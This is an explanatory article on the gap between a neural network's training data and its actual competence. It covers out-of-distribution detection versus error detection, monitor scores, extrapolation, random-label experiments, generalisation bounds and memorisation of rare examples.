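# What a trained neural network knows and how it differs from the information in its training data

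## The assumption that a network knows what its training set contains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the label "cat". To train the network, engineers collect examples of inputs paired with correct answers, run the network on them, measure how far its outputs are from the answers, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds of training, the network usually gives the right answer on nearly all of the examples and on most new inputs of the same sort.

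A trained network's abilities come from its training examples, so it is natural to assume that it knows what those examples contain and little else. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a large body of safety research, on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, rests on this assumption. OOD detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from somewhere other than the source of the training examples. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), whose survey dates the term to 2017, give the usual motivation, which is that a self-driving car should alert a human and hand over control when it meets an object that was absent from training. A monitor is a component that accepts or rejects a network's outputs while the network is in use.

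The assumption still appears in teaching material. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that networks generally work very well when the input resembles the training set (interpolation), but that "failure is almost guaranteed" when it does not (extrapolation). Valdenegro-Toro also acknowledges that a model can consistently get some examples wrong even in the training set.

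The assumption combines two claims, that a network gives right answers on inputs like its training data and that it gives wrong answers on other inputs. Both hold on average. As Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, networks usually do well on data from the same collection as their training examples, and their accuracy falls as inputs become less like that data. But a monitor has to assess each input individually, and average accuracy over thousands of inputs does not show whether the network is right about a particular one.

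### Training set, distribution and network

The training set is a finite list of inputs and their answers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Theorists treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible pair of input and answer. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) gives the standard definition, in which the draws are independent and come from one distribution whose form is unknown. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from another.

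Unlike either of these, the trained network is a function that returns an output for every input of the right format, including inputs that no distribution of photographs would produce. The training set constrains this function at 50,000 points. Elsewhere, its values also depend on the network's architecture, the random initial weights and the details of the training algorithm.

The definition of knowledge that matters for safety is behavioural: a network knows something if it correctly answers questions about it, on inputs that were not in its training set. Some of the later cases also need a second definition, in which knowledge is information stored in the weights, whether or not the network produces it when asked. A network can have knowledge in one sense but not the other, and much of the research on language models concerns this gap.

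Guérin and colleagues give the behavioural sense an exact form. Let Ω(x) be the true answer for an input x and f(x) the network's answer. The model scope of f is the set

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

that is, all the inputs on which this particular network is right. A perfect error monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects every other. A perfect OOD monitor accepts every input from the training distribution and rejects every other. The second definition does not mention f at all. Two networks trained on the same photographs, one excellent and one hopeless, would have the same perfect OOD monitor, although their errors have little in common.

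The term "model scope" has no settled meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also describes inputs as out of model scope, but in the sense that the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction normally relies on. Below, model scope always refers to whether the network's answers are right or wrong.

### Right and wrong answers on either side of the boundary

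An input can be in or out of distribution, and the network's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Guérin and colleagues illustrate them by running a 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 test photographs at increasing levels of artificial brightness.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution** | An unaltered photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An unaltered photograph of a frog, labelled as something else |
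| **Out-of-distribution** | The cat at the highest brightness, still labelled "cat" | A heavily brightened photograph of a dog, labelled "plane" |

If the assumption were true, only the top-left and bottom-right cells would be filled, and OOD detection would be the same as error detection. The frog is an in-distribution error, so an OOD monitor that works as intended accepts it, and the wrong label reaches whatever system uses the classifier. With the bright cat, the monitor rejects a correct answer, which makes the system less available.

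Unlike the bright cat, an OOD input from a class the classifier has no output for is always misclassified. If the only outputs are cat and dog, for example, any answer for a frog is wrong. But the classifier can still make errors on in-distribution inputs.

Other researchers have needed the same separation. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a study of radar-image classifiers, calls data "out-of-task" when the classifier's accuracy on them is poor, and judges whether data are out-of-distribution (OOD) by their distance from the nearest training examples. Its classifier was trained on synthetic radar images, and the paper predicted before the tests that real images of the same ten classes might register as OOD but still be in-task.

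### Scores, and how researchers grade them

A deployed monitor has no access to the true answer or to the training distribution. It computes a score for each input and compares that score with a threshold. Most existing methods compute the score from either the network's outputs or its internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither approach measures whether an input is out of distribution.

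The simplest output-based score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier computes one raw number z per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking e^z for each class and dividing by the sum over all classes. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 become about 94%, 5% and 2%. The score is the largest of these, here 94%, and the monitor rejects inputs that score low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for two tasks that they stated separately: predicting whether a classifier is wrong, and predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution. They also warned against reading the probability literally. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. (Whether stated probabilities match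 the actual rate of right answers is a property called calibration, which a score can lack and still rank inputs usefully.)

Feature-based scores use the list of numbers that the network computes internally just before its final answer. The monitor records these features for the training examples, finds their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together, and gives a new input with features z the Mahalanobis distance

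√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Classifier monitors usually compute a mean for each class and measure the input's distance to the nearest one. A large distance marks the input as unfamiliar.

Researchers grade a monitor by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the inputs it should have rejected that it did reject, and precision is the share of its rejections that were correct. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 images, and an error monitor rejects 80 images, 40 of which the classifier got wrong. The monitor's recall is 40/50, or 0.8, because it missed 10 errors. Its precision is 40/80, or 0.5, because it also rejected 40 images that the classifier got right.

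Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Its value therefore depends on which cases are counted as positive. Valdenegro-Toro trained a digit classifier and tested whether its uncertainty could separate digits from pictures of clothing. With clothing as the positive class, the AUROC was 0.97, though some clothing still received very low uncertainty and some oddly written digits received high uncertainty. This AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score separates clothing from digits and doesn't show which digits the classifier misread.

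### A network fitted to a parabola

The scope of a network can differ from the range of its data, as a one-dimensional case shows. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce the function x² from points between −3 and 3. Each network had a single layer of twelve ReLU units. Each unit computes max(0, wx + b) for its own w and b, which is flat on one side of a point and a straight slope on the other. A weighted sum of these units is a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit, so each network could produce at most twelve bends and thirteen segments.

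Rocha and colleagues then varied the data and kept the architecture fixed. With 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced training points, the networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 bends, while the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data added almost no new bends but improved the positions of the bends that the architecture already allowed.

More training data cannot remove the rest of the error. A straight segment of width h that joins two points on x² misses the curve by up to h²/4, and lowering the segment to its best position halves this to h²/8. Thirteen equal segments across a range of length 6 are each about 0.46 wide, so even the best arrangement is off by about 0.027 in places.

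Outside the training range, the architecture matters more. No training points lie beyond x = 3 to produce another bend, so the last segment continues indefinitely, roughly as 6x − 9. This gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Rocha and colleagues also fitted networks of 64 units with other activation functions in place of max(0, ·). With the S-shaped sigmoid, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the network followed the parabola better than the others as far as x = 6, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. All of these networks fitted the training range almost exactly, and their different behaviour outside it came from the activation function.

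When the output is a number, "right" means within some tolerance, and the model scope depends on the tolerance chosen. If a user can accept an error of at most 0.01, the twelve-unit network's scope has gaps inside the training range, because its largest error there cannot be less than 0.027. If an error of 0.5 is acceptable, the scope extends past the end of the data, because the line 6x − 9 differs from x² by (x − 3)², which stays under 0.5 until x reaches about 3.7.

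A network can also be right everywhere on some targets. The function |x| is two straight lines that meet at zero, and a ReLU network trained on a range containing that bend extends the function with essentially no error at any distance. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to two conditions: the architecture can represent the target exactly, and the data determine which of the representable functions it is. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets the first condition but not the second if the training data cover only three teeth, so the network will not produce the other forty-seven.

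Rocha and colleagues argue from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation matches the structure of the process behind the data. The parabola example doesn't establish this, because a classifier needs only the right label, and an inexact function can give the right label far from its training data, as with the brightened cat. They limit their claim about runaway lines to networks that output an unbounded number and do not normalise their internal values. They note that image and text networks often drift towards one constant output as inputs become less like the training data.

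### Why "in-distribution" is hard to pin down

The parabola's data had clear boundaries at −3 and 3, but photographs and documents have no such endpoints. The formal definition of "in-distribution" refers to the distribution behind the training set, and nobody has more than a sample of it. Guérin and colleagues report that in practice, researchers count the test images that came with the training set as in-distribution and choose some other collection as out-of-distribution.

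Out-of-distribution (OOD) data can mean very different things. It can contain new classes (semantic shift), or the old classes under new conditions, such as rain or a failing camera, with the labels still valid (covariate shift). Some researchers also include adversarial attacks, which are images altered imperceptibly to cause an error. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, which counts any difference in distribution, and propose four types instead: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only for a limited kind.

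Within a single kind of shift, such as a change in brightness, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images is a matter of degree. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues examined had an accuracy of 93.7% on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These accuracies don't show where the images leave the distribution. A threshold on accuracy would set a boundary, but being OOD would then be a property of a set of images and one network, and a monitor judging single inputs could not use the threshold.

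By one traditional definition, interpolation means that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the existing points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed that this almost never happens for data like images. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 that threshold is already about 11 trillion points, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

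Test images can also fall outside the hull of the training images when a network's internal features are used to describe them. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and described each image using 10 of the network's 512 features, chosen at random. About 90% of ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 30 features, about 1% did. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull does not predict failure, since networks perform very well on such test images.

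In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputed part of this. He found that most test examples do lie inside the hull of the training set in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He also found that the hull is the wrong criterion, because measures of closeness to the training examples track accuracy better. These findings give some support for distance as a rough guide to error, but none for a sharp geometric border. Guérin and colleagues go too far when they infer from the hull result that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. A new draw from the training distribution is in-distribution by definition, even if it falls outside the hull. It is harder to tell whether an image of unknown origin could have been such a draw.

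Sometimes researchers do not know what their own training set contains. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories, and its makers published no definitions of the categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of the collection, found that later studies had used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution (OOD) test material, although the training set already included receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume". These tests would have counted it as an error when a monitor correctly accepted a receipt as familiar. A training set can also lack examples that belong to its categories. Valdenegro-Toro describes a cat-and-dog dataset that is missing certain breeds, which leaves holes in the middle of the distribution, and he counts those breeds as OOD even though they are cats and dogs.

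The boundary is even less clear for language models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that training on text from the whole web has blurred the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. If the distribution includes everything people have written and everything anyone could form by recombining it, hardly any question falls outside it.

Because the boundary of a training distribution is vague, people can draw it after seeing how a model performs. They can call any input the model fails on out of distribution and any input it handles correctly in distribution, which explains nothing. The term is informative only if someone can apply it before seeing the model's answer and the failures then occur on the inputs labeled out of distribution.

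Safety papers do not always follow that rule. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) discuss a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign appears in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network fails to learn a third sign because of the training settings the engineers chose, rather than a lack of data. Hodge and colleagues class all three as out-of-distribution (OOD) in one respect or another. In the third case, OOD means "where the model fails", so the claim that OOD detection catches failures would be true by definition.

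An input is within a model's scope when the network's output f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x), so this definition doesn't require drawing a border around the training data. It does require that a true answer exist. Guérin and colleagues call the concept unambiguous, yet they ask whether the dog in their most heavily brightened image is still a dog. People can determine the label for most test images, which lets researchers count a network's errors directly. A monitor in use has no labels, so it relies on scores for unfamiliarity or uncertainty.

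## Image classifiers trained on random labels, wrong labels and rare examples

A classifier can give the expected label for every image in its training set and still have learned nothing that applies to other images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with CIFAR-10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images with a class drawn at random, so one photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". The network still learned the assigned label for every training image, although one would expect training to stall or slow considerably when the labels have no relation to the images.

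Training succeeded with unchanged settings and took longer by only a small constant factor. The table gives the results for three networks trained without regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

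| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than a guess among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks could also fit images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased.

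A network trained on random labels stores 50,000 labels in its weights but has no knowledge in the behavioural sense. It would still have the same perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor as the network trained on true labels. The example is extreme because no method could predict random labels, but it shows that perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

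### Capacity bounds and the replies to the random-label experiment

Before 2016, the standard explanation for good test accuracy was limited capacity. Capacity is the range of labellings that a type of model can fit. If a model can fit only a few labellings of 50,000 images, and it fits the true one, it has probably found a real pattern. Theorists expressed this as an upper bound on test error, equal to the training error plus a term that grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples.

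One such measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity. For a problem with two classes, written +1 and −1, it takes n images x₁, …, xₙ, draws n labels σ₁, …, σₙ at random, and finds the function h in the model class H that agrees with them best:

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is near 0 if no function in the class can fit noise, and reaches 1 if every random labelling has a function in the class that fits it. The random-label experiment is close to a direct measurement of it, and suggests a value near 1 for ordinary image classifiers. At that value, the generalization bound based on Rademacher complexity permits any test error.

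Other capacity measures fail for the same reason. The Inception network had the same architecture, training algorithm and zero training error whether its labels were true or random, so a bound on test error computed from those facts alone is the same for both runs. The bound must be at least 90% to hold for random labels, so it cannot explain why the test error was only 14% with true labels. Regularisation does not explain it either, because random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy by only about three points, to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n inputs with d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

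The main reply is that theorists already had bounds which avoid the problem. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He relies on PAC-Bayes bounds and a simpler relative, the countable hypothesis bound, which for error rates is

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

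Here P(h) is the weight we assign to each possible function h before seeing the data, the weights add up to 1, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. A convenient choice is to assign a weight of about 2^(−b) to a function that takes b bits to describe. The bound then depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on how many other functions the architecture could have represented.

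With 50,000 training images, zero training error and a 5% chance that the bound fails, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a bound of about 26% on its test error. A network that has fitted random labels cannot compress that far, because 50,000 random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and any network that reproduces them all needs at least that many bits on average. Its bound is 107%, which is no restriction because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which capacity measures could not do.

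For a long time such bounds were too loose to be useful. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first meaningful ones for networks of practical size, but described them as "far from tight" and estimated that a sharp bound would need about ten times more compression. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) obtained tighter bounds and concluded that compression alone explains many of the ways networks generalise. According to Wilson, the 2022 paper shows that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

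Wilson also reproduces the random-label behaviour without a neural network. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases for higher powers, fits simple data with a simple curve and also fits pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, perfectly fits CIFAR-10 with some labels altered, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are changed. These models share what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent almost any function but favour simpler ones among those that fit the data.

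A small experiment in *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, June 2025) illustrates this preference. Feder and colleagues trained a network of 7,154 weights on 10,000 examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the real labels, random labels, or random images in place of the digits. They then estimated the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which measure how strongly the network's predictions respond when its weights move in each of 7,154 independent directions. With real data, the eigenvalues dropped quickly, so most directions hardly affected the predictions. With random labels or random images, they barely dropped, which means that fitting the data took up nearly all of the network's weights. Feder and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that far more settings of the weights produce roughly the same simple function than produce any particular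 complicated one, so a learner that averages over settings needs less data to settle on a simple function. Their evidence from trained networks is slight (one small network on a laptop), though they cite other studies that found similar eigenvalues.

Researchers still dispute whether the bounds explain generalisation or merely accompany it. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025; Shuofeng Zhang, not the Zhang of the random-label paper) changed details of training that barely affect test error and checked whether various measures stayed equally steady. Many did not. When they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with a different optimisation algorithm, one popular measure of weight size fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, although the errors on these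 differ widely. They report that the tightest compression bound also fails their tests. The marginal likelihood, roughly the probability that random weights fit the training set, did track corrupted labels, and Wilson relies on it too. It ignores the training algorithm, so it cannot fully explain why trained networks generalise.

All of these bounds concern average error rather than individual images, so the outcome of this dispute matters less to a monitor than it may seem.

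### Classifiers that reproduce wrong labels at the same rate

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, changed the label of 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set to "cat" and trained a ResNet until it fitted every label. On the test set, the network classified roughly 30% of the dogs as cats, and its predictions for the other classes were unaffected.

The network could have avoided these errors by giving dog-like images their most common label, since 70% of the training dogs were still labelled correctly. In a similar experiment with another pair of classes, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 100%. The network's share of wrong answers stayed close to the share of wrong labels throughout, whereas an ideal classifier would have kept choosing the right class until wrong labels passed 50%, then switched abruptly to the wrong one.

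In another version, the network had only two labels, "animal" and "object", and 30% of the cats were labeled "object", so only 3% of all labels were wrong. The trained network called about 30% of test cats objects and classified other animals almost normally, even though no label distinguished cats from dogs or horses.

Nakkiran and Bansal call this distributional generalisation. Ordinary generalisation means that a network's average error is about the same on training and test inputs. Their version makes the same comparison for many other quantities, such as the fraction of cats labelled "object". They conjecture that it holds for any grouping L of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. If f is the network and y the training label, then across new inputs x the pairs

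(L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y)

have nearly the same distribution. The conjecture requires a network that fits its training set completely. A ResNet stopped early does not show the effect, because it has not fitted the wrong labels. Nor does an MLP, which cannot tell cats from dogs well even when trained on the true labels.

The result is less strange when you consider a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training dogs are labelled "cat", then about 30% of new dogs will have one of those as their nearest neighbour and be labelled "cat" too. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for this classifier. They suspect that networks behave in a similarly local way, but they did not prove it.

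According to a related conjecture, two networks of the same kind, trained on separate samples from one distribution, should agree on new inputs about as often as each is right. An engineer monitoring a network could then estimate its accuracy from how often the two agree, without labeling the new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal caution that this works only on the training distribution and only for the average error.

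Researchers deliberately added the wrong labels in these experiments. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a related tendency with naturally occurring errors. On test images whose original labels were wrong, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. Correcting the labels did not change the rankings of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But if the prevalence of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6%, an 18-layer ResNet would overtake the 50-layer version when scored on the corrected labels.

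### Rare examples and the memorisation score

If a training set contains thousands of pictures of dogs, a network doesn't need to fit the few with wrong labels. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner does need to fit rare examples, even though some of them are useless.

His argument starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, which differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few subgroups are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A learner often cannot label a subgroup reliably until it has trained on at least one member. In a training set of n images, many subgroups will appear exactly once. Some of these each make up about 1/n of the distribution, so learning them improves accuracy. Others are so rare that they will practically never occur again, and some of the single images are mislabelled. One image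 is not enough to tell these cases apart. A learner that does not fit isolated images therefore misses the useful ones too, which substantially reduces its accuracy on a long-tailed distribution.

To measure this, Feldman defined the memorisation score of a training example. It is the chance of getting example i right when the network has trained on it, minus the chance when it has trained on everything else:

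mem(i) = Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with i ] − Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without i ].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. An ordinary photograph of a dog scores near 0, because a network can classify it correctly after training on the other dog photographs. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat labelled "chair". A network can fit that label if the image is in the training set but would never produce it otherwise, so the score is close to 1. The expected average score over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. If training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 76%, the average score is about 0.24.

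Computing the score directly would mean retraining many times without each example in turn, which for 50,000 images takes millions of runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated the scores of all the images in a dataset from one set of networks. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), giving each network a different random 70% of the training set. Any given image was therefore in the training data of about 70% of the networks, and its estimated score is the difference in accuracy on it between those networks and the rest.

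About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if odd and mislabelled images were the least useful in a dataset.

Feldman and Zhang found stronger evidence by calculating how much each training image changed the accuracy on each test image. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image had a large influence on a test image. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. As the theory predicts, memorising the removed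 images had mainly helped with a few similar test images.

Some of this reflects how the dataset was made. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in most of those pairs the images looked alike without coming from the same set. MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs. Other architectures with similar accuracy memorised much the same images.

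Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. A monitor that measures distance in such features could therefore treat a memorised training image as typical, even though the network would have misclassified it without training on it. Engineers also can't find such images by looking for training errors, because the network fits nearly all of them (a later case includes a monitor built without misclassified training images).

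*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the theory to language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorisation. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate method has to store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. But *SoK* (2023), a survey, points out that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both get high memorisation scores, so the score does not distinguish between them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes a proof that accurate learners must memorise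 subgroups seen once, but adds that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

Further evidence comes from differential privacy, which deliberately limits memorisation by preventing any single training example from having much effect on the result. Feldman cites networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST under this constraint and 99.2% without it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. The theory predicts that the loss of accuracy is greatest for groups with few examples.

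### A subgroup seen once in 50,000 images

Suppose hairless cats make up one in 50,000 of the images from some source, and an engineer draws a training set of 50,000 images from it. The chance that the set contains no hairless cats is about 37%, the chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Suppose it contains one, correctly labelled "cat".

The engineer could find the image's memorisation score by training 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of the data. About 2,800 of the subsets would include the image and 1,200 would not. Suppose 2,772 of the 2,800 networks trained on the image label it "cat", but only 120 of the other 1,200 do, because the other hairless animals in the set are dogs. The score is then 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89.

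Now suppose that training on this image raises the network's accuracy on new hairless cats from 10% to 60%. Overall accuracy improves by 0.5/50,000, or 0.001 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images has only an 18% chance of containing a hairless cat, so the test accuracy won't show the gain or the 40% of hairless cats that the network still gets wrong. If the training image had been labeled "dog", fitting it would have made the network worse on hairless cats, and the test accuracy wouldn't have shown that either.

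Each case is negligible, but Feldman calculated what they amount to together. He assumed 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 17% of the images, or 8,500, are then the only one of their subgroup. A subgroup seen exactly once has an expected frequency of 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common classes, and a learner guesses on these images instead of fitting them, it gets 90% of them wrong. The loss is

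8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner is wrong on about 15% of new images in this model, because about 17% of them belong to subgroups with no training example and a guess among ten classes fails nine times in ten. (The two figures of 17% agree for a general statistical reason, which also underlies a lower bound on language models' errors about facts seen once.)

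With 500,000 training images, the engineer could expect ten hairless cats, and the chance of having fewer than two would be about 0.05%. In the Zipf model, the share of new images from unseen subgroups would fall from 17% to about 2.4%. It would fall less with real data, because the number of rare subgroups may be unlimited, and enlarging the dataset keeps adding subgroups that appear only once.

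Every new image of a hairless cat is in-distribution, so a classifier that labels one a dog makes an in-distribution error. A monitor based on distance might well reject the image as unfamiliar. That would count as a false alarm in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection but as a success in error detection.

### Causes of in-distribution error

Five common reasons why networks err on inputs from their own training distribution are rare subgroups, wrong labels, ambiguous inputs, shortcut features, and limits of the architecture or the optimisation. More data would help with some of these more than others.

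Wrong labels are common even in standard datasets. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten of them, then had five people review each flagged example. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three reviewers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard.

| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
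| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average is at least 3.3%, and could be higher because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. These figures come mostly from test sets, where a wrong label can make a right answer count as an error. The effect is limited for CIFAR-10. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested made about 630 errors on 10,000 test images, and the 54 confirmed label errors could explain at most about a twelfth of them. In a training set, wrong labels can teach the network to make real errors. More data helps if the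 mistakes are random and the training method averages over them, but not if the labellers consistently make the same mistake. Most of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed were systematic. On Nakkiran and Bansal's account, more data also does not help a network that keeps fitting every label.

Some inputs have no single right answer. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong, the reviewers settled on the algorithm's alternative for only 1,428. For the rest, they judged that both labels applied or that neither did, or they reached no majority. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If people would call a blurred shape a potato 60% of the time, "potato" is the best available answer, but people will disagree with it 40% of the time, however many shapes the network has trained on. More data can only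 improve the accuracy of the probabilities the network assigns. Such an image may also look ordinary, in which case a measure of unfamiliarity will not pick it out.

Errors on rare subgroups shrink as the dataset grows, but slowly when there are many such subgroups. The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning there is too little data to settle on one model. An engineer who knows which subgroup is short of examples can collect more of them, which is much cheaper than enlarging the whole dataset. An unfamiliarity score is more promising for this cause of error than for the other four.

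A shortcut feature usually accompanies a class but does not define it. If 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can reach high accuracy by detecting grass, but it may then misclassify a cow on a beach, even though both kinds of image are in-distribution. Ten times as much data from the same source still has 95% of its cows on grass, so the shortcut works just as well. But the network also has ten times as many exceptions to fit, which may lead it to learn better features. Adding images chosen to break the association is a more reliable remedy. The network may also label another animal on grass "cow", possibly with high confidence because the background is familiar.

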